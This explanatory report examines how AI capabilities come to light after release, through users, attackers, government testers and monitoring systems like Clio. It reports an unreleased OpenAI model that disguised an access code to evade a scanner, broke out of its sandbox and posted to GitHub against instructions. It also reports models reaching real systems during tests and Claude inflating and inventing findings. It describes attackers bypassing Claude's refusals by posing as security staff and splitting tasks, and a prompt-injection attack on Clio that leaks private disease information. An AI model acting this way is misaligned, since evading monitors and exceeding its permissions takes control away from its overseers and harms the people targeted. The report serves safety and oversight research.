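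OpenAI already knew about this ability. Its 2023 system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, mentions testing whether the model could name the city in a picture. heise online notes that earlier models could also locate photos. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites a TechCrunch comparison in which GPT-4o, an older model that could not reason with images, gave the same correct answer as o3 "more often than not". Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* suggests that an example in OpenAI's announcement of o3 started the craze.

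TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's safety report on o3 and o4-mini did not discuss people using the models to work out where a photo was taken. OpenAI replied that visual reasoning could help with accessibility, research and emergency response. It said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and watched for abuse. These measures mainly concern who is in a picture, but a stalker who already knows that needs only the location. Tom's Hardware was worried about doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as their address, so that others will harass them.

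Within two days of the release, users had shown in public how easy the ability had become to use, and anyone could repeat the result on the released model. But they had not discovered an ability that the developer had overlooked.

### A spying operation built around Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. MITRE, which runs a public catalogue of cyberattacks, says only that the group is "likely" Chinese.

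The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers built a scaffold that divided each operation into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from looking at a network to attacking it and which data to take.

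Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers bypassed this safeguard by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and by giving the model tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The bypass worked long enough for some of the intrusions to succeed, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. At its peak, the group was making several requests per second, faster than any person could type. Anthropic's threat intelligence team spent ten days working out the extent of the operation while the company banned accounts and notified the organisations affected.

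Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but did not say what it counted as a unit of work. In its two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours while the operator spends two to ten minutes, and for two to six hours while the operator spends five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share ranges from about 1% to 14%. None of these figures seems to include building the scaffold, which people presumably did before the attacks began. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the operators could leave Claude alone for long periods than that they contributed only a tenth of the effort.

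While spying for the attackers, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers had doubts about the account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, the traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders in their own systems. Dan Tentler, an expert on security breaches, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to cooperate so much better than everyone else could. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the case, which it used to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it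 was also admitting that its safeguards had failed and that spies had used its product against governments, which is bad publicity. The operation very probably took place, but the claim about how much of it ran without people is harder to accept without the underlying data.

Beaumont's point matches Anthropic's own description. The group relied mostly on free, standard tools for testing network security, and Anthropic writes that the group's custom software "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". A few months earlier, the company had also reported that an attacker was using Claude for intrusions under close human direction. Goemans and colleagues accordingly treat the 2025 operation as a systems gain.

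The attackers mainly put a known ability to a new use. But Anthropic said that it had expected these abilities to develop and was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale, so it may have underestimated how long Claude could continue such work with little supervision. Outsiders certainly built the system, using a commercial product, but nobody else can reproduce the result because only Anthropic and the attackers have the records.

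A year later, attackers were still mostly using AI for familiar methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Richard Horne, the agency's head, attributed the danger to the scale at which attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These observations cover only the attacks that investigators recognised, so they may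 undercount new methods, which are harder to recognise.

### The British government's hardest test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before and after release. It measures their hacking ability by building "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company with a deliberate way in.

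AISI then made harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it follows many standard defensive practices. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design. Nobody planted a way in, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether a model could find and exploit a route that the designers had not intended.

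AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The costs are estimates of model usage.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
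| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The figures in many headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have such a streak less than one time in twenty.

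The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone undetected in a real company or kept their access once someone tried to remove them. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after first breaking in. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The error probably also affected GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and if so, it cannot explain why the Astra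 models did so much better.

AISI cut the range off from the internet, which helps prevent models from reaching real systems during tests. Martin reported in September 2026 that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached such systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

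OpenAI had less reason to be surprised, because it had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, when it released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, stated that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says a model can qualify for the rating by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. AISI saw the models do this in Zero Energy and said the results supported the rating. Irregular, a company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, had also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hard security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

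GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical, was the only model whose rating the test could have called into question. A success in Zero Energy would have suggested that the rating might be too low, but Sol failed every time. AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes.

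AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it, so this is not strictly a case of discovery after release. AISI published the results about two weeks after the launch. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months. AISI is an outsider and knew exactly which versions it was testing. Its 23 successes leave little doubt that the ability is real, although other testers would need access to the range to repeat them. As with the photos, however, the developer already knew about the ability. AISI independently confirmed it and reported a cost and a success rate on a network that OpenAI had not designed.

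### What each kind of discoverer has

| | The public | Attackers | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Months or years | Until someone notices them | Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, after five months of preparation |
| Motive | Curiosity, usefulness, attention | Stolen information | Measuring the danger |
| Money | $20 a month for o3 | Unknown, but with state support in the 2025 case | $168 or $429 for a typical successful run, plus the cost of building the range |
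| Safeguards | On | On until the attacker gets past them | Off |
| Who hears first | Everyone, including the developer | The attackers, then the developer if its monitoring works | The testers, the developer and parts of the government |

Testers who don't have to get past safeguards can spend all their time studying a model's abilities, but their results may overstate what a customer can get the model to do. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The roughly one in twelve requests that got through might be enough to help a patient attacker with a single task, but an intrusion takes a long series of tasks, and each one gives the company another chance to detect the attacker through its monitoring. OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a version of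 GPT-6.2 that refuses less but is still monitored, so some outsiders can now explore abilities that ordinary customers rarely see.

If the median costs are typical, all 23 successful runs of Zero Energy used roughly $7,000 worth of computing, which a criminal gang could easily afford. The five months of work by specialists would be harder to match, but attackers can target existing networks instead of building one. AISI had to run the same test many times to measure how often the models succeed, whereas an attacker needs only one success. GTG-1002 could fail against most of its targets and still get something valuable.

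AISI designed a test to detect one kind of ability, while users of o3 tried photos of restaurant menus, balconies and hillsides without being asked. But people playing a guessing game will not systematically measure an error rate, and an ordinary user who stumbled on a new way to attack networks might not recognise it or know whom to tell.

Because these resources differ so much, Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of trying to find the most it could ever do. A model that poses little risk when a curious customer uses it may still be dangerous when a state-backed group does.

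How quickly the news reached the public also varied. Users posted their location guesses within a day of o3's release. Anthropic detected the spying operation in September 2025 and disclosed it in November. AISI published its result about two and a half weeks after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gave organisations official advice at the same time. Customers had the model by then, though with its safeguards on.

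### What the public record leaves out

Published cases are a poor guide to how often attackers find new abilities, because they mainly involve careless attackers. GTG-1002 was noticed because it sent thousands of requests faster than a human could. A group that worked slowly, or spread its requests over several companies' models, would be much harder to notice, and Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. The NCSC attributes much of the recent rise in attacks to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open-weight models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Developers of open-weight models have no record of what people do with them on their own computers.

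Failures also go largely unreported. People seldom post the photos that a model placed on the wrong continent, and attackers do not publish lists of the networks they could not enter. Anthropic's account is unusual in giving both an approximate number of targets and a rough idea of how many intrusions succeeded, but without the victims' names, nobody else can check whether the handful it confirmed were the only successful intrusions.

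The number of published cases has nevertheless grown quickly. An index entry for a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 lists 37 labels like GTG-1002. Either better monitoring or more misuse could account for much of the increase. Separating the two would require knowing how many operations Anthropic missed each year.

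## How developers notice discoveries and decide which matter

OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build web pages, while Anthropic found the 2025 spying operation by examining activity on its own systems. Developers can now analyse millions of conversations at once, and researchers have urged them to watch public websites more closely. Developers then have to decide which leads deserve their attention.

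### User reports, the press and abuse investigations

User reports are the oldest and cheapest way for developers to learn of new abilities. Users who write in have already recognised a result as surprising, a step that is hard to automate. But many users don't know what the developer already knows, and those who do may tell their friends or followers rather than the developer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists the ways the company may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, concerns raised by employees, support tickets and reporting forms, notifications from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams look for the cause and work out how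 far the problem extends.

This procedure starts when something goes wrong. The framework describes no separate way for users to report a discovery that involves no incident, such as a model playing chess unusually well.

Abuse investigations also start from a suspicious account or pattern of requests, and investigators then work out what the person was doing. They may learn about an ability in the process, as Anthropic did when it saw how long Claude could work for the spies with little supervision. But an abuse team has no reason to investigate a harmless new ability.

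### Sorting a million conversations

A company has to look at ordinary use to find patterns that nobody has reported, but reading the conversations one by one would be slow and intrusive. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built, in which Claude does most of the reading.

Clio first prompts a model to summarise each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and to leave out private details. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means sorts these lists into groups. A model then writes a title and short description for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories for an analyst to browse.

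Suppose a few hundred people start asking Claude where their holiday photos were taken. Their conversations may share few words, but summaries of them would be alike, so Clio would probably group them. An analyst could notice the new group without knowing to look for it, especially since the display can colour groups by how fast they are growing.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at the same rate 100 million would cost about $49,000. But the test measured accuracy on ordinary topics, so it gives little evidence of whether Clio would pick out one extraordinary conversation.

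Clio's first published findings came from a million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website. Building web and mobile apps accounted for over 10% of them, and smaller groups included dream interpretation, crossword hints and running games of Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were making the same kind of request.

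These findings mostly describe what people ask for. A group of conversations about unsolved mathematical problems would show that people were trying to solve them, but Anthropic would have to check the answers to learn whether Claude had succeeded.

A later study came closer to measuring ability. In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported a pilot in which three outside groups each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that one group, the model-testing organisation METR, had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI and compared those estimates with the time the tasks actually took. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. An unexpected jump in the time saved on one type of task could alert a developer to an ability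 its tests had missed.

The answers depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. The outside groups could see only totals for each category, so they could not read a conversation to check whether Claude had misclassified it. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users, who do less casual and creative work with it than WildChat's users do with theirs.

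### Whether anyone searches for new abilities

At least one developer has said that it searched for unknown abilities as well as misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by itself. Anthropic's announcement of its Clio system (*Clio*, 2024) says that the company used Clio after the launch "to screen for emergent capabilities and harms we might have missed". Tamkin and colleagues describe the same exercise as a search for "unknown unknowns".

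The reported results all concern safety. Anthropic's staff improved their safeguards, learned more about possible harms and acted against accounts that broke the rules. Neither description mentions an ability that the search uncovered. Anthropic may have found none, or may not have disclosed what it found.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to gathering information about a model's capabilities after its release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting, public leaderboards, and monitoring of software repositories, forums and social media. Companies must consider these methods but don't have to use them all. The European Commission notes that the chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

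OpenAI's framework treats what testers elicit from a model in a one-time effort as a lower bound on the abilities that may emerge in use, and it includes monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments. But the detection channels it describes in detail are for incidents. The public record therefore contains one clear example of a developer searching its users' conversations for new abilities, but no discoveries from that search.

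Goemans and colleagues also suggest that developers follow X, Reddit, GitHub and the research paper site arXiv, along with leaderboards for AI agents such as SWE-bench and Cybench. When someone publishes a better scaffold or prompting method, developers would retest their released models. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they write only that developers "may consider" this, which suggests that it was not yet routine in June 2026.

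A company that followed this advice would have learned of Slatton's chess results within a day, and of the ARC scaffolds as soon as their creators published them. It would have missed the spying operation, because the attackers published nothing. People also post about successes more than failures. Still, public posts are easy to monitor and cover models that run on other people's computers, and the company can read them without examining anyone's private conversations.

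### A hundred thousand false alarms

Searching private conversations automatically is difficult because the interesting ones are so rare. Suppose that 50 conversations in 100 million show an ability unknown to the developer. A detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then finds

0.99 × 50 ≈ 50 real cases

and raises

0.001 × 99,999,950 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

Only about one flagged conversation in 2,000 is a real case, because ordinary conversations outnumber real cases two million to one. A detector with the same error rates would look excellent in a test where half the conversations were real cases. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 8,300 hours to check them all, or more than four years of full-time work.

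Two-stage review makes the task manageable. A fast detector examines everything, and a slower, more careful one examines only what the first has flagged. If the second stage has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, about 49 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. One in three of the remaining cases is real, and a person could check them all in about 12 hours. However, each stage misses some real cases. If the second stage caught only 80% of the real cases it received, about 40 would be left.

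In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. A second model might well wrongly flag the same material. If it flagged 10% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 0.1%, 10,000 would remain.

The second stage therefore works better if it uses a different kind of evidence. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies combine a classifier's warning about dangerous content with evidence of an unusual rise in computing use before anyone inspects the logs. A developer who suspects a new ability can often check the result directly by running the code or putting the proof through a proof checker, whose output doesn't depend on how the conversation was worded.

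Grouping the flags also saves time, because a reviewer can dismiss a thousand Dungeons & Dragons conversations at once. But if a real case ends up in the wrong group, the reviewer may dismiss it with the rest.

Abilities are easier to find than misuse in one respect. If 50 conversations show the same ability, a company needs to notice only one, whereas missing 45 of 50 attacks would be a serious failure. It could therefore use a much stricter detector that catches 10% of real cases and wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a million. In a single stage, that would produce about 5 real cases and 100 false alarms. If the detections were independent, the chance of missing all 50 cases would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if all 50 came from one person using the same unusual prompt, the detector might miss every one.

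Even these calculations are generous to the detector, because a developer can't measure its catch rate without known examples of the ability.

### What monitoring cannot see

Developers cannot see how people use open-weight models on their own computers, or how some users of closed models use them. The published Clio research excluded business customers and everyone who connects their own software to Claude. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some of that software traffic, but not traffic from certain trusted organisations whose agreements bar the company from keeping their data. Organisations with confidential data or unusual expertise have good reason to want such agreements, and they are well placed to find abilities that others miss.

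Private scaffolds also hide discoveries from developers. When Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each ARC puzzle, OpenAI received the requests, but Greenblatt's own software tested the programs and chose an answer. Someone reading the requests would have seen many failed programs and had no easy way to know that the whole system worked. A user can also divide a task among several companies' models, so no company sees all of it.

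Clio is also weak at detecting rare events because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that something is absent. In ordinary research runs, it discards small groups to protect privacy. With a minimum of 50 conversations per group, the 50 real cases in the example would be kept only if Clio put them all in the same group.

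Cloud companies could in theory detect some of what developers miss, since they own many of the computers on which people run open-weight models, but Goemans and colleagues see major obstacles. Inspecting what customers do on hardware they rent directly might require new methods of computing on data without exposing it, and might still be illegal or too expensive. Measuring only how much computing customers use would be less intrusive, but heavy use may be too common to stand out.

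### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, work and families, and many would object to a company searching those conversations for discoveries. Anthropic says its analysts see only groups of conversations. Clio prompts the model to omit private details from the summaries and group descriptions, drops small groups, and uses a model to check the final descriptions. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final output.

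In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how an outsider might defeat all these protections. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations mixed with real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease.

The attacker writes a conversation that mentions the known details about the victim and contains hidden instructions for the models inside Clio. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies, and the victim's similar conversation may become the 50th. The hidden instructions then tell the model that describes the group to include the victim's disease. If Clio puts the victim's conversation in a different group, it discards the attacker's group as too small and the attacker learns nothing.

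The attack revealed the disease in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker's confident answers were almost always right. Clio's final check failed to catch major leaks. The attack succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew, and the real system handles far more conversations than the test did.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. For the 2026 pilot it also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately consider an attacker who plants conversations and later reads the published results. Outside researchers and their acquaintances might be able to do both. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on how much any one person's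 data can affect the output, and point to Urania, a system that provides them. Tamkin and colleagues had judged such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions.

The attack matters most when a company publishes its results or shares them with outsiders. An internal search for new abilities requires neither, so this attacker would have nothing to read. But for internal safety searches, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Users then have to trust the company's limits on who may see the results. The same changes make rare discoveries easier to find, so a company can't have the strongest privacy protection and the most sensitive search at once.

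### Six steps for a reported ability

Developers and regulators have documented parts of a procedure for assessing a lead, mainly for incidents and pre-release tests. Applying the full procedure to abilities that users report is still a proposal.

| Step | Documented practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the result | OpenAI investigates the cause and extent of safety incidents | Repeating a credible user's result on the same model version |
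| Check whether the ability is new | No set procedure in OpenAI's framework or the EU code | Searching earlier tests, older models and the training data |
| Compare with what people can do without the model | OpenAI's risk levels for biological and chemical weapons use this comparison | Making the comparison for each serious report |
| Estimate the cost and skill needed | Goemans and colleagues say that developers increasingly consider an attacker's resources in their tests | Recording the cost, attempts and expertise behind each report |
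| Match the ability to a capability threshold | OpenAI has defined risk levels, and the EU code requires them for the main risks | Checking each serious report against them promptly |
| Assign an owner and a deadline | The EU code requires owners for risks and sets deadlines for serious incidents | Setting a deadline for an ability that has harmed nobody |

A claim that Google executives made about Bengali in 2023 shows why the order matters. It came from inside the company, but a developer could receive the same claim from a user. On 16 April, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google's AI. Virtualization Review's *Emergent Abilities* quotes the presenter, Scott Pelley, as saying that a program had "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language it had supposedly not learned in training. James Manyika, a Google vice-president, added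 that with very little prompting it could "now translate all of Bengali". The program was PaLM, a language model Google had also used to study step-by-step reasoning.

Developers can check a reported ability by reproducing the result. Manyika gave no test or score for his claim about "all of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what the phrase meant and how Google had tested it, BuzzFeed News reported. A month later, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported PaLM's results on about 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia in 44 languages, including Bengali. The paper scored translations into English with BLEU, which rates their similarity to a human translation from 0 to 100. In the group of less common languages that included Bengali, PaLM averaged 31 without examples and 35 with five. PaLM could translate these languages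 to a useful degree, but those averages don't support "all of Bengali".

Developers should check whether an apparently new ability is actually new. Google had already shown PaLM answering questions in Bengali at a conference in 2022. The model had also been trained on Bengali text. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper gave Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. That share of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens is about 200 million tokens, and the Daily Beast puts it at roughly 194 million.

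Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesman, Jason Post, said the model had learned by itself to translate and to answer questions. That claim is more plausible, but Google had overstated it too. At the 2022 conference, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

Briakou and colleagues, who included Google researchers, searched the training data for such sentences. They used software to find passages that mixed English with another language, then matched sentences with the same meaning. They found about 43,000 matching Bengali and English texts in some 16,000 passages. The software makes mistakes, especially with less common languages, but it would have to be wrong almost every time for Pichai's statement to be true.

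The translations were in the data by accident, and it is uncertain how much PaLM depended on them. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the passages containing translations. In a model with 1 billion parameters, removing them cut the average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English by 7.4 BLEU points. With 8 billion parameters, the loss was usually 2 or 3 points. Nobody repeated the experiment with the full PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. A model that large may have learned to translate Bengali largely from separate Bengali and English texts, so Post's narrower claim could be partly right.

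The same study did find that earlier tests had understated how well PaLM could translate out of English. Researchers usually told PaLM which language to produce by giving its English name, such as "French". When Briakou and colleagues used the language's own name, such as "Français", the translations improved greatly. In the group that included Bengali, the average rose from 28 to 42 on chrF, another 100-point scale. PaLM had often been replying in the wrong language, and the new prompt raised the share of replies in the right one from 69% to 99%. The advantage disappeared when the prompt contained five examples.

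One way to judge a discovery is to compare it with what people can do without the model. Millions of people speak both Bengali and English, and software could already translate between them. PaLM might have offered convenience or better quality, but it gave people little that they could not get elsewhere. A dangerous ability may give them much more. OpenAI's second risk level for biological and chemical weapons applies if a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

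The importance of a discovery depends partly on the cost and skill needed to reproduce it. By Manyika's account, a few prompts were enough, so anyone with access to PaLM could have done the same. A dangerous ability that any customer can get in a minute is a more immediate threat than one that takes an expert six days and $40,000, unless the expert publishes the method.

Developers can judge a newly discovered ability by checking it against a capability threshold. Translating Bengali doesn't meet any of the levels that OpenAI has defined for cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. It could help someone spread propaganda in another language, but OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. The company says it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A developer that applied the same rule to user reports could act on a serious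 one without waiting for proof.

**Each report needs an owner and a deadline.** A translation team could have handled the Bengali report without urgency, although Google also needed someone to check its executives' statements before they went on television. A report that a model could break into well-defended networks would need a senior owner the same day. Under the EU code, companies can meet their duty by making the executives in charge of research or products responsible for the risks and having another executive, who has no such role, monitor how they handle those risks.

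The code's fixed deadlines apply only after serious harm, or when a company has reason to suspect that its model was involved. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If someone discovers a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, and the discovery undermines the company's case that the model is safe, the company must update its report on the model "within a reasonable amount of time".

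## Access, rewards and legal protection for outside discoverers

Users find abilities that a company's own tests miss, which gives the company a reason to release its model. About two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI wrote that it had learned things about the use and abuse of language models that it could not have learned without real users.

### Release as a way to learn

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, makes this a general principle, which the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case a careful company treats each system as more dangerous than it looks, which is the reason OpenAI gives for initially holding back GPT-2. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems.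 Under those conditions, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because misuse of the current system reveals which safeguards the next one needs and society has time to adapt.

The argument works best if each step is small, but users' discoveries can make a step larger. For example, the people who got GPT-3 to write out its working gave the public a noticeably stronger system without a new release from OpenAI.

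Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the post assigned the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Nobody can have such evidence about an undiscovered ability, so a company that strictly followed this rule would release models whose dangers it had overlooked.

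OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers better evidence for learning from use. Employees were trying out an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, and it got around restrictions in ways the company's tests had not covered. It once split an access code into two disguised fragments to hide it from a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited use. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, working under close monitoring, so an opponent of early public release could also cite this case.

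The episode also shows how fast a discovery can spread. In one internal test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. It had instructions to post its results only on OpenAI's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in, and published the method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but competitors in a public contest had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

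That method was harmless, but instructions for an attack could spread just as fast. A developer can add a filter to a closed model or withdraw it, but once it has released a model's weights, it can only apply what it learns to the next model. OpenAI says that before sharing a model's weights, a developer should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

Open weights make discovery easier. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that Meta's Llama models were popular with safety researchers partly because researchers could test them on their own computers without risking their accounts.

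### Giving some people access first

A company can also give a new model to a limited group and widen access later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use the model for defence and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

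In an update that May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved that rating.

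Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview could find software flaws. The partners' work showed how many it could find. It also showed that people could not repair the flaws as fast as the model found them, which testing the model alone would not have revealed. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. One bank used the model for another purpose, to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

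In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so limited release mainly gave time for repairs. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

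OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to ordinary customers in September 2026, but at first gave its advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to selected customers of a second programme, Daybreak Red. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 new flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. These results come from OpenAI's own tests rather than from its customers, although Mozilla's ratings provide some outside confirmation.

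The two approaches suit different kinds of discovery. Fifty security-minded organisations will search thoroughly for software flaws, but they are unlikely to notice that a model can play chess or settle a question about primitive sets. Releasing Astra with some functions restricted kept the variety of users but relied on safeguards that a determined user may bypass.

With either approach, the company chooses who gets full access. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections might get no reply.

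### What the bounties pay for

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, through schemes called bug bounties. AI companies now run similar schemes for their models.

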